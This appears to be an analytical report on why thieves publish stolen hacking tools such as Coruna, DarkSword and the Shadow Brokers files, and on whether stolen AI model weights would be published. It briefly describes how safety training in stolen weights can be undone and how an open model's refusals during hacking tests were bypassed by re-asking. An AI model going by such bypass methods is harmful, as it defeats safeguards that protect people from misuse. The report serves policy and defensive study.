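The best available figures on infections come from iVerify's annual report of November 2026. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) says that about three quarters of the infections iVerify detected involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. The company found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans among consumers and 0.7 among businesses. Cole said it had scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer devices, which would mean a few hundred infections, or perhaps as many as a thousand.

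These numbers are not a reliable estimate for all iPhone owners. The consumer figure comes from people who used iVerify's free checks, and people who already suspect a problem are more likely to use them. But restarting a phone can erase DarkSword's traces, so the scans would have missed some infections. iVerify also sells protection against these attacks and benefits from publicity about them. Its finding that criminals outnumbered spies among its detections is probably more reliable than the rate, though scans are also less likely to detect spies who target a few carefully chosen people.

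### Did publication make the difference?

iVerify compared Coruna to EternalBlue, and both were apparently state tools that ended up with criminals. But Coruna and DarkSword infect only phones that load a malicious page or advertisement, which makes a sudden worldwide outbreak like WannaCry much less likely.

Publication probably increased criminal use of DarkSword, though it is hard to say how much of that use would have happened anyway. Google saw only surveillance companies and suspected state groups using the kit before March 2026, and criminals were using it widely afterwards. On the day of its first report, before the kit appeared on GitHub, iVerify warned that copies taken from live attacks were easy to reuse and that both kits were for sale on the second-hand market. GitHub made DarkSword free and easy to find, but criminals with some money or skill could probably have got it elsewhere.

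Coruna is the clearer case. By the end of 2025, criminals were using the complete kit against large numbers of strangers, months before any researcher described it publicly. Nobody is known to have published it before then. Each new holder was less careful and less selective about targets than the one before. A tool sold to a single discreet buyer may therefore still reach criminals, as Williams had reason to realise when he found his code with a broker in South Korea.

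Stolen tools seem to spread more slowly when they are resold privately than when they are published. WannaCry's makers put EternalBlue into a worm within a month of its release. Coruna's developers appear to have finished its latest version around December 2023, and the kit took about two years to reach the fake finance websites. That delay gave iPhone owners far longer to install Apple's patches, but nobody could warn them to do so while the kit was circulating in secret.

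## Why the thieves published: the motives compared

Four of the five best-documented cases ended with secret hacking tools or manuals on the public internet. In the fifth, Peter Williams sold his employer's tools privately, and nobody appears to have published them.

| Case | Thief | Publisher | Delay before release | Known attempt to sell | Most likely motive | Evidence for that motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
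| Hacking Team, 2015 | Phineas Fisher | Phineas Fisher | Unclear | None | Political principle: to expose and ruin the company | Fairly strong: the hacker's words and conduct agree over several years |
| Vault 7, 2017 | Joshua Schulte | WikiLeaks | Ten and a half months | None | Revenge for Schulte; exposing the CIA for WikiLeaks | Moderate: the verdict settles who took the files but not why |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | Unknown | Unknown people using that name | Up to three years | Auction, price lists, subscription | Harming and embarrassing the NSA, perhaps also a Russian signal | Weak: almost all circumstantial |
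| Williams, 2022–25 | Peter Williams | Nobody | Not published | Eight private contracts | Money | Strong: contracts, payments and a confession |
| DarkSword, 2026 | Unknown, and perhaps nobody stole it | Unknown | More than four months after the first known use | None by the publisher | Unknown | None |

How long the Shadow Brokers waited to publish is uncertain. *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* (Schneier, 2016) dated the theft to 2013, the year of the newest files in the first release, but someone could have copied those files later.

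Even less is known about DarkSword, whose developer and leaker are both unidentified, according to iHeart's *Millions of iPhone Users Vulnerable After Hacking Tool Posted Online* (2026). Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global* suggests that the leaker captured the kit from a live attack. If so, the leaker paid nothing for it and lost little by giving it away, and a weak motive, such as a wish to show off, would be enough to explain the release.

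### Three motives and how to tell them apart

In a failed sale, the holder wants money and publishes the files either because no acceptable buyer came forward or to carry out a threat against someone who refused to pay. The holder would not have published them if someone had made a good enough offer.

Political signalling is meant to change a government's conduct. Publishers show the government what they have or are willing to do, and would hold back if it gave in.

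When the motive is embarrassment, the publisher's goal is to humiliate the victim. The publisher may want revenge for a personal grievance or may believe on principle that the victim deserves exposure. Finding a buyer or getting a policy changed would not have prevented the release.

Since nobody can observe what a publisher would have done in other circumstances, an investigator has to look for acts that are likely under one motive and unlikely under the others. Someone who really wants to sell will approach a broker in private, ask a price that buyers actually pay and let them test the tools. Williams did all of this, and he didn't need a reputation to do it. It is unclear whether the Russian broker even knew his real identity, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026). The Shadow Brokers instead held an auction so public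 that Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, likened it to a criminal asking for payment in "new, marked, sequential bills", as quoted in The Week's *A shadowy group has released top-secret NSA hacking tools*.

A publisher who is signalling to a government has to let it work out what they want, and should keep some material back to threaten it with later. The best evidence of signalling would be a pause in the releases after the government gave way. A publisher who only wants to humiliate the victim has less reason to ration the material or make demands, and may choose files because they make the victim look foolish. Mockery is poor evidence for any of the motives, since a seller can use it to advertise and a spy can use it as a disguise.

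People have drawn different conclusions about the Shadow Brokers from the same evidence. In the week of the first release, Schneier thought the culprit was an outsider and "probably a government", according to CircleID's *Code Released by Shadow Brokers Raises Alarming Concerns* (2016). Former NSA employees told Motherboard that it could be a rogue insider, according to OODA Loop's *Former NSA Staffers* (2016). The independent analyst SwitHak first believed the group wanted money, then thought its motive was political activism because the prices were absurd, and finally settled on a state that wanted to harm the United States. One reason was that the group was in no hurry to collect the little money it received, though SwitHak admits that its constant new sales offers point the other way.

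### What makes a signal believable

In signalling theory, a state's threat is believable if making it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would be unwilling to make. Anyone can claim to hold a rival's secret tools, but a government that publishes a working exploit loses the use of it. Publishing therefore shows both that the government has the tools and that it is prepared to make sacrifices. Russia could have published good exploits for this reason, even though losing them seems to be evidence against its involvement.

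But a signal works only if the right government receives it and understands it. The Shadow Brokers denied being Russian and asked for money. *The Shadow Brokers hack is starting to look like Russia vs. NSA* quotes their first post, which was addressed to the "Wealthy Elite" and warned of the danger that cyberweapons posed "to their wealth and control". American officials would have struggled to read that as a request about sanctions. Russia could have explained itself in private, in which case outsiders saw only the confusing public part of the exchange. A state that hides its role in a leak is harder to retaliate against, but the better it hides, the less its target can learn from the signal.

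### Leaks as manufactured scandals

War on the Rocks' *Hack-and-Leak Operations and U.S. Cyber Policy* defines a related practice, the hack-and-leak operation, as using hacking to get secret material and then releasing it to the public. In *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020), James Shires, a cybersecurity policy researcher, examines four such operations against people involved in US politics between 2016 and 2019. He describes them as deliberate attempts to turn the public's moral judgement against the target. People publicly blamed governments in the Persian Gulf for all four, and the governments denied it.

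A leaker risks making the public more interested in the hack than in the secrets. To see how often this happened, Shires collected up to 50 of the top Google results for each of four cases and judged from the headlines whether each article was mainly about the hack or the leaked material. Coverage of the leaked emails of Yusuf Al-Otaiba, the United Arab Emirates' ambassador in Washington, was mostly about their contents. Coverage of the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's leaked messages was mostly about who had hacked him, and coverage of the other two cases was split about evenly. This measure is rough and does not show whether readers changed their minds.

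A thief of state tools runs less of this risk. News of the theft alone is humiliating for the NSA, whose job includes breaking into other people's computers. Almost any coverage would embarrass the agency, so the Shadow Brokers did not need to reveal any wrongdoing. Shires also found that each new release brought another short burst of attention, and that large collections lend themselves to repeated releases. The group's staged releases were therefore a good way to get attention, whatever its motive.

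### When one act fits several motives

In *The Public Interest Hack*, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman compares two 2011 hacks by the hacker movement Anonymous. She explains that Anonymous attacked the security contractor HBGary Federal in revenge for its chief executive's attempt to identify the movement's members. The hackers published the company's emails and wiped its systems. The emails turned out to include a plan to use dubious and illegal methods against WikiLeaks, so the revenge also exposed something that mattered to the public. Later that year, hackers who broke into Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, were looking for evidence of wrongdoing from the start. Both hacks ended with a security firm's emails online, and nobody could have told from that result alone which one was done for revenge.

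The leak from Conti, a ransomware group, is harder still to classify. After Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a researcher published its internal chats and then its source code, according to ITPro's *Conti source code leaked by Ukrainian researcher*. The researcher was punishing the group, humiliating it and perhaps warning other gangs to stay out of the war. The researcher also locked the code with a password and promised to give it only to trusted people, which suggests some concern about arming other criminals. None of this looks like a failed sale, but the evidence does not show whether the motive was embarrassment or signalling, and the researcher may not have distinguished between the two.

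Schulte's theft raises a similar problem, because he and WikiLeaks probably wanted different things. Revenge may explain why he sent the files, but it doesn't explain why WikiLeaks released them in 26 batches.

### Ransomware and the threat to publish

Ransomware gangs routinely publish stolen files after a failed sale, which in their case means the victim refused to pay. Many copy a company's files before encrypting them and threaten to post the copies on a leak site, a website the gang runs for this purpose, unless the company pays. Publishing the files earns the gang nothing from that company, but it helps the gang collect from later victims, who can see that it carries out its threats.

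Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang expects to attack 50 more companies and demand $200,000 from each. If a record of publishing raises the share of victims who pay from 20 to 25 percent, the gang earns an extra $500,000. A thief with only one collection to sell has no such future income to protect.

Ransomware gangs charge victims to keep stolen data private, because victims have the most to lose from publication. The Shadow Brokers made a similar offer in May 2017. When they announced their subscription service, they said they would disappear for good if a "responsible party" bought all the data before they sold it to subscribers. The US government was the obvious candidate, but it had little reason to accept. It could not have checked that the group had deleted every copy, so the NSA would have had to replace the tools even after a sale.

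Leak sites are a poor guide to how often data thieves publish, because they mainly list victims who have not paid and may never list a company that paid quickly.

### A simple decision rule

A thief's choice can be written as a comparison of four values:

- G is what the thief gains from publication, including satisfaction or political influence.
- R is the added risk of punishment: the rise in the chance of getting caught, multiplied by how bad that would be.
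- K is the value of keeping the files, including secret use and the chance to sell or publish them later.
- S is the value of a private sale, after allowing for buyers who cheat and the risk of getting caught selling.

The thief publishes if G − R is greater than K and also greater than S.

The numbers below are invented and measure value in arbitrary points. Publication raises the insider's chance of getting caught by 20 percentage points, and the insider would lose 200 points if caught, so R is 40. A completed sale would be worth 60 points, but the chance of completing one is only 50 percent, and the risk of arrest subtracts another 10 points, so S is 20.

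| Thief | G | R | G − R | K | S | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy agency | 30 | 5 | 25 | 80 | 5 | Keep |
| Criminal | 5 | 15 | −10 | 20 | 50 | Sell |
| Aggrieved insider | 70 | 40 | 30 | 5 | 20 | Publish |

A spy agency has little to fear from the police and would gain something by embarrassing a rival, but it gains far more by secretly using or studying the tools. A criminal gains almost nothing from publishing them. An insider has no team to use the tools and no safe way to reach a buyer, but badly wants to hurt the employer, and so has reason to publish. An insider without a grudge would choose differently. Williams had found a buyer willing to pay for years of support, and if he had no grudge against his employer, he had little to gain from publishing.

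Anyone who fills in the values afterwards can make the rule fit any outcome, for example by saying that a thief who published must have wanted to very much. The rule is useful only if the values are estimated from other evidence, such as market prices or the thief's earlier behaviour. It also assumes that people weigh the consequences, and an angry employee may not.

### What changes when the victim finds out

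K and S fall when the victim discovers the theft and again when a patch comes out. Neither event does much to reduce the humiliation publication can cause.

| Thief | What the victim has done | G − R | K | S | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy agency | Discovered the theft | 25 | 30 | 2 | Keep |
| Spy agency | Had the flaws patched | 25 | 10 | 1 | Publish |
| Criminal | Discovered the theft | −10 | 15 | 18 | Sell |
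| Criminal | Had the flaws patched | −10 | 12 | 5 | Keep |
| Aggrieved insider | Discovered the theft | 40 | 3 | 8 | Publish |
| Aggrieved insider | Had the flaws patched | 35 | 1 | 2 | Publish |

In this example, the spy agency decides to publish after the patch because it has lost its better alternatives, though publication is no more attractive than before. With a G of 10 instead of 30, it would still keep the files. The criminal keeps the patched tools to use against people who haven't updated, as the gangs with Coruna did. A criminal who wanted to frighten future victims, as ransomware gangs do, would have a higher G and might publish.

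The insider's added risk falls from 40 to 30 after the theft is discovered, assuming investigators will search for the thief whether or not anything appears online. The added risk might instead rise for an insider whom the FBI already suspects, because a new release could provide the missing proof.

Two of the real cases fit this pattern. The Shadow Brokers failed to sell EternalBlue in January and gave it away a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* reports that Apple released the last of its DarkSword patches in February 2026. The code appeared on GitHub a month later. In *Three lessons from DarkSword*, Pazukhin and Avraham (2026) report that the leaked copy worked less than half the time in their tests, whereas professional buyers expect a success rate of at least 90 percent. Whoever posted it was therefore probably not giving up a large sum of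 money.

Other releases do not fit this pattern. Phineas Fisher published Hacking Team's Flash exploits, and the Shadow Brokers released the firewall exploit EXTRABACON, while the flaws were still unpatched and the tools were worth the most. A thief who wants to publish strongly enough can give up the money a zero-day would sell for.

If the pattern is real, a victim that gets the vulnerabilities used by its stolen tools patched may make the thieves slightly more likely to publish. It should still get them patched, because a published exploit does far less damage when a patch exists.

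The rule applies separately to everyone who gets a copy, and the files become public if any one of them publishes. If each holder independently had a 10 percent chance of publishing, another invented number, the chance that at least one of five would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The first thief's caution therefore offers limited protection once the files have been resold. The resale market has already ended the exclusivity of some iPhone exploits, according to iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole, cited in CyberScoop's *DarkSword's GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*.

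### Why the table gives no percentage

Four of the five thefts led to publication, but the rate among all thefts could be much lower, because publication makes a theft more likely to become known. Three of the cases became famous because somebody published the files, and DarkSword drew much of its attention for the same reason. The public knows about Williams only because the FBI learned that a foreign broker had his employer's code. Nobody knows whether the number of hidden thefts is closer to five or 500. If it were 95, and none of those led to publication, the true rate would be 4 percent.

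It is also unclear what to count. The Shadow Brokers' files may have come from several thefts, and DarkSword may not have been stolen at all. At least three separate groups were using DarkSword before anyone posted it, so counting each holder's decision would give a different answer from counting each collection once. Even with a perfect count, we could not infer much from five cases about a thief with different aims or a different kind of file.

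The motives in the table are less certain than the events, because publishers sometimes lie. In 2016 someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 released emails from the Democratic National Committee and claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. US prosecutors later charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the operation, but Russia denies involvement. Al-Otaiba's leakers presented themselves as campaigners against corruption, used a Russian email provider and borrowed the name of a website that Russian intelligence had used. Shires points out that such imitation makes it harder to tell who is responsible. In an earlier article, Shires suggested that the Russians behind the Democratic leak might have used the "Yemen Cyber Army", which had released documents from Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry, as a practice run.

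Accusations of this kind can also be wrong, since almost any leak that hurts a government will lead somebody to suspect its enemies. War on the Rocks' *The Leak That Targeted the Leakers* (2025) argues that a leak presented to hackers as North Korean secrets appears to have been an influence operation meant to damage trust between hackers and Western intelligence agencies.

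## Would someone who stole AI weights publish them?

Someone who stole an advanced model's weights to use or sell them would probably keep them private, at least while the model was better than any that people could download for free. An angry employee, a campaigner for open access or an extortion group whose victim refused to pay would have much more reason to publish them. The thefts of hacking tools are only a partial guide, because a thief gives up less by publishing a model than by publishing an exploit.

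### How weights differ from exploits

| | Exploit | Weights of an advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Usually small | Hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes |
| Hardware needed | An ordinary computer | A server with many AI chips |
| Can a patch disable copies? | Yes, where owners install it | No |
| How value declines | Often slowly until the flaw becomes known, then faster | Steadily, as other models catch up |
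| Does publication end the thief's own use? | Often, against careful targets | No |
| Can the owner recognise a copy? | Usually, from the code | Easily from the file, but not from the model's answers |

A model with a trillion parameters, used here to mean weights, takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that large files make theft easier to notice or prevent, and suggests physically limiting the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. At one megabit per second, copying the same model would take about six months.

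Limits on network transfers do not stop an employee from carrying data out on a portable drive, as Williams did with Trenchant's code. Large thefts can also go unnoticed where nobody is monitoring, as the theft from the CIA did for months. A model's size does not prevent publication either, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download.

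Hardware is a bigger obstacle. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 11 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, though compression can shrink the file to about a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. RAND lists only two things a thief needs to use stolen weights: this computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights. Governments and large companies already have the chips. A lone insider would have to rent them, and so would lose less than they would by giving the model away.

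A developer can correct or withdraw the version it sells, but not a stolen copy. It can't rely on the model's built-in safeguards either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do this when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused their hacking tasks, because they could get past the refusals by asking again.

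A thief who publishes stolen weights can keep running them, since no patch will stop them from working. But the thief loses exclusivity and usually reveals the theft. Revealing the theft may hurt the thief more than losing exclusivity, because a developer that learns of it will look for the way in and close it. Continued access is worth more than any one model to a spy who can copy each new model as it appears.

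If a thief published an exact copy of the weights, the developer could identify it immediately by comparing files. Further training would change the weights, but often only slightly, so the developer could probably still recognise the model. It would be much harder to recognise if the thief kept the file private and let outsiders see only the model's answers, since models trained on similar text can sound alike. Publishing the weights therefore gives the developer its best evidence of what was stolen. If the developer had marked each recipient's copy differently, it might also learn whose copy it was.

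### How long stolen weights stay ahead

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly measures how long a thief would have something the public did not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lag with an index that combines many tests. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than in October 2025. AISI looked only at hacking ability, as did Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026).

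| Open-weight models compared | Ability tested | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models up to October 2025 | General | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Best models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

AISI gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, 70 short hacking tasks. The model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a longer simulated attack on a company's network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers these longer simulations weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

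By these figures, a model stolen on its release day would stay ahead of the best free alternative for roughly four to seven months. A model stolen two months after release would stay ahead for two to five months, and one stolen before release would stay ahead for longer.

The real lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into seven or eight. Open models also trailed by an average of eight points on Epoch's own scores, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that such tests give an incomplete picture because they run every model in the same simple setup, without the software it was trained to work with.

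An average lag may also be a poor guide to when open models will match an unusually capable one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

The weights keep some value after free models catch up, because the thief has avoided the cost of training. Better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. At that rate, and ignoring changes in chip prices, a competitor could match such a model for $39 million after eight months and about $10 million after two years.

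### Models that have already leaked

In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sold AI writing and image tools, and the company's image-generation model soon appeared on file-sharing networks. Nobody has publicly established who did it or why.

The weights of Meta's LLaMA language models leaked without a break-in. Meta announced the models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Any approved researcher could have passed on the files. The leaker's motive is unknown, but there was no known attempt to sell the model, and the leaker most likely wanted more people to have access to it.

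In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed and watermarked copy of one of the company's older models. He said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. The employee has not publicly given a reason.

RAND counts LLaMA, and arguably the Mistral model, as cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. But these leaks are weak evidence of whether someone who stole a closely guarded model would publish it. Meta was already giving LLaMA to researchers for free, and Mistral had shared its model with customers, so whoever leaked these models gave up little by publishing them. The leaks do show that a developer has to worry about everyone it trusts with a copy, including people who mean no harm.

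### What thieves were stealing by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief who kept a stolen model secret would give its developer no warning.

The developers' defences are another reason for caution. RAND describes five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with security assessments who placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, the companies can repel ordinary attacks but are exposed to the most capable states. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it needs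 to invest more against such threats, while OpenAI said it had many layers of protection. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

The closest recent incident involved Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a financially motivated group broke in and that intruders reached the company's development machines later the same month. Fireworks later said it had found "impact" to some customers' datasets and "incomplete models" (quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*). That wording does not show that anyone copied a finished model, and the customers' models were not a leading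 developer's weights.

Criminals were widely stealing access to models instead of their weights, a practice called LLMjacking. They take a customer's login details or find a company's model that anyone on the internet can reach, then use the model at the victim's expense. Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and received more than 127,000 requests from outside. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that one group sent instructions to the decoy for breaking into websites, stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Using a stranger's account saved the group money and hid its identity.

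The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google's researchers found stolen access on sale at discounts of up to 97 percent. At the largest discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the developer blocked the account.

At those prices, a criminal who only wants to use a good model has little reason to steal its weights. People who would steal them want something a stolen login cannot provide, such as a model that has no safeguards and that nobody can switch off, knowledge of how the developer built the model, or a way to hurt or blackmail the developer.

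### What each kind of thief would do

RAND sorts attackers by their resources and skill. Its middle category includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. Stopping them may require similar defences, but they could want very different things from the same stolen weights. RAND focuses mainly on preventing theft, so any prediction of what a thief would do next has to rest on motives and the hacking-tool cases.

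#### A rival state

A state with enough AI chips would have good reason to keep the weights to itself. It could use the model to find flaws in other countries' software, analyse intelligence and speed up its own AI research, without the developer watching. Publishing the weights would give the same model to that state's other enemies and prompt the developer to search its own network.

A state that stole AI weights would have more reason to publish them than it would with the NSA's tools, because it could keep using the model afterwards. It might publish to hurt an American company's sales, or to show that the United States cannot protect its most valuable technology. It would give up less by publishing if it had already lost its access to the developer or had too few chips to use the model much. But to do most of the commercial damage, it would have to publish within the first few months,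 when secret use is also most valuable. A state would therefore probably publish only if embarrassing its rival mattered more to it than using the model secretly.

#### A rival company

A company that stole a competitor's weights would struggle to explain why it had published an exact copy. It would gain more by studying them, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. The company could use those methods in every later model, and publishing the weights would share the methods with its other competitors.

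A thief could instead use the stolen model to train its own and release that. Something similar may already be happening without stolen weights, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, three US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

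DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their models' weights. If the accusations of distillation are right, some of Claude's abilities have already reached the public through those weights. But the accusers are a competitor and a rival government, and outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributed to any particular model. A company that can get part of what it wants through false accounts also has less reason to risk a break-in.

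#### An extortion group

An extortion group could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid, as ransomware gangs do with stolen data on their leak sites. The developer might consider paying a great deal to protect a model that earns billions. But paying would not guarantee that protection, because the group could demand more money later or sell its copies to a state.

If the developer refused to pay, the group would want to publish the weights to keep its threats credible. It would lose little by doing so if it had no chips to run the model on. But releasing a dangerous model would draw far more attention from police and intelligence agencies than releasing a company's invoices, and some groups would prefer to sell the weights quietly to a government. Publication is still a realistic outcome, and paying might be the developer's only way to prevent it, though even that might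 not work.

#### An insider seeking money

Williams is the obvious precedent for an employee who sells weights to one buyer. The employee would want the theft to stay secret, both to avoid arrest and to sell the next model, and the buyer would want it kept secret too. Publishing the weights would start an investigation into a fairly small number of people, particularly if the developer had followed RAND's advice to limit who can access them.

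The employee might publish the weights if the sale failed, but deleting the files would be safer for them. A carefully planned theft could also involve no weights. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and a buyer with enough chips might pay well for that knowledge.

The larger risk comes after the sale, when the insider no longer controls what happens to the copy, as Williams discovered.

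#### An aggrieved insider

An insider with a grudge has the clearest motive to publish. An angry AI researcher would be in much the same position as Schulte. The researcher would have no data centre to run the weights and perhaps no buyer for them, but could publish the employer's most valuable secret in an afternoon, and an arrest would not make it secret again.

Several things could deter an employee from publishing the weights. Prosecutors would seek a long sentence. Many AI researchers worry about misuse of the models they build, and many own shares in the company. An employee who wants to expose the company's wrongdoing can leak emails or safety reports, which would be more persuasive than the weights and would not give anyone a dangerous tool. These are good reasons to expect few such leaks, but one employee with access who disregards them could still publish the weights.

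#### An advocate of open access

Someone who believes that powerful models belong to everyone would steal the weights in order to publish them. Phineas Fisher showed that a person with strong principles may release working tools rather than sell them. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks show how easily a model can spread once people outside the developer have copies.

But an advocate of open models has less to gain from theft while those models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. The advocate could wait for the next free release and get nearly the same result without risking prison. A leak could also lead governments to restrict open-weight models, which would harm the advocate's cause. The temptation would grow if the lag became much longer, or if developers kept their best models for a few customers. Few advocates could break into a leading developer, so an employee or trusted partner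 who shares their views is a more likely source than an outsider.

### Would the value of exclusivity keep weights secret?

The argument that thieves will keep stolen weights private because exclusive access is valuable depends, first, on the thief being able to use the model. A state or a large company could do so, but an individual would have more difficulty, since they would need to rent a server or find a buyer.

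It also assumes that the thief would have exclusive access to protect. If the stolen model is already on sale, the developer and its paying customers can use it too. The thief's only exclusive advantage is a version without safeguards or monitoring, and that advantage disappears if free models of similar ability appear a few months later. The assumption is much more plausible if the model is unreleased, or if the developer offers its most dangerous abilities to only a few customers.

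Publishing stolen weights would destroy only part of their value to the thief, who could no longer sell them at a high price but could still run the model.

Finally, the argument assumes that the thief cares about this kind of value. Phineas Fisher and probably Schulte did not, or at least cared more about harming the owner. It is therefore persuasive about states, companies and people who steal for money, but it does not rule out publication by other thieves.

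### Is one willing publisher enough?

The opposing argument is that copies will spread, and that a single holder who wants to publish can make the model public. It is true that the other holders could not stop this person.

Stolen weights are less certain to end up with many holders. Resellers passed the Coruna iPhone kit from spies to criminals, but weights are harder to resell because fewer buyers can run them. A buyer who paid millions for a lead over competitors would also have reason not to share them. But even a single government might spread copies across several agencies and contractors. A developer may also lawfully place copies with cloud companies or government customers, and each of these adds people who could leak the weights.

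The argument also needs a real chance that each holder would publish. Suppose that every holder independently has a 0.5 percent chance of publishing in any given month. With *n* holders over *t* months, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.995^(*n* × *t*).

If each of five holders independently had a 0.5 percent chance of publishing the weights each month, the chance that at least one would publish them is about 14 percent over six months and about 45 percent over two years. The monthly figure is invented, and real holders are not independent. Five offices of one intelligence agency follow the same orders, so together they may be hardly more likely to publish than one office alone.

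The difference between six months and two years matters more for weights than for exploits, because exploits keep working on devices whose owners have not updated them. If a stolen model took two years to spread, as Coruna did, open models would probably have matched it more than a year before it became public. The leak would embarrass the developer but add little to what criminals could already download.

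Stolen weights could still leak even if the first thief is careful. But the spread of copies is likely to lead to a harmful leak only if it happens within months, or if the model is so advanced that others need years to match it. Otherwise, the main danger is a first thief who already wants to publish the weights.

### Publication or secret use: which does more harm?

The harm that publication adds depends on how soon a similar model would have become free anyway. In the simplest case,

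counterfactual harm = extra harm per month × months until an equally capable open model appears.

If criminals with the leaked model caused an extra $100 million of damage a month, for example, a four-month lead would add $400 million of damage and a seven-month lead would add $700 million. This probably underestimates the harm, because other developers could study the leaked weights and build on them, which might make every later open model arrive sooner or be more capable.

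Models with strong hacking ability are the most worrying case for which there is good evidence. In 2026, a joint British and American test used 41 vulnerabilities from the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, while Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, could not complete the hardest stages. A leak of a leading American model would suddenly have given criminals a much better model for hacking.

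It would also have been cheap to use. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and AISI thought a human expert would need about 20 hours for the full attack. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack, but an attacker who could afford a thousand attempts wouldn't need most of them to succeed.

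If a state used stolen weights in secret, there would be fewer attackers than if the weights were published, and they would usually pick their targets. The victims would be government departments, defence companies and power grids more often than hospitals or shops. But nobody would know to prepare. The state could collect zero-days for months and save them for a war, and if it still had access to the developer, it could steal the next model too. A stolen model might also help it build a better one, which could matter more than any single attack.

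If a model's main danger is hacking, publishing it would probably do more damage in the first few months than using it secretly. The state that stole it would have the model either way, but publication would also give it to every criminal who could rent a server, and EternalBlue showed how much harm people can do with a state's tool in that time. Secret use could be worse if the model were far ahead of all others, because the thief would have an advantage that nobody could match or measure. The comparison also depends on the thief, since a reckless government might use a stolen model to launch another attack like NotPetya without publishing the weights.

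### What defenders could do after a release

Defenders could not disable a published model, but they could fix many of the flaws it would find. The developer would know which model had leaked, and could give software makers and hospitals free access to that model or a newer one, without the usual limits on security work. It could also help them search their own systems before attackers did. AISI describes the months before open models catch up as a window for preparation. A leak would immediately remove most of that time, so work defenders had already finished would help much more than work they began afterwards.

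After someone finds a flaw, organisations still have to install the fix. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released a patch, and a model that finds hundreds of flaws would leave hospitals and small companies with even more updates to install. Governments could pay for people to install them, and organisations could disconnect old machines that nobody can update.

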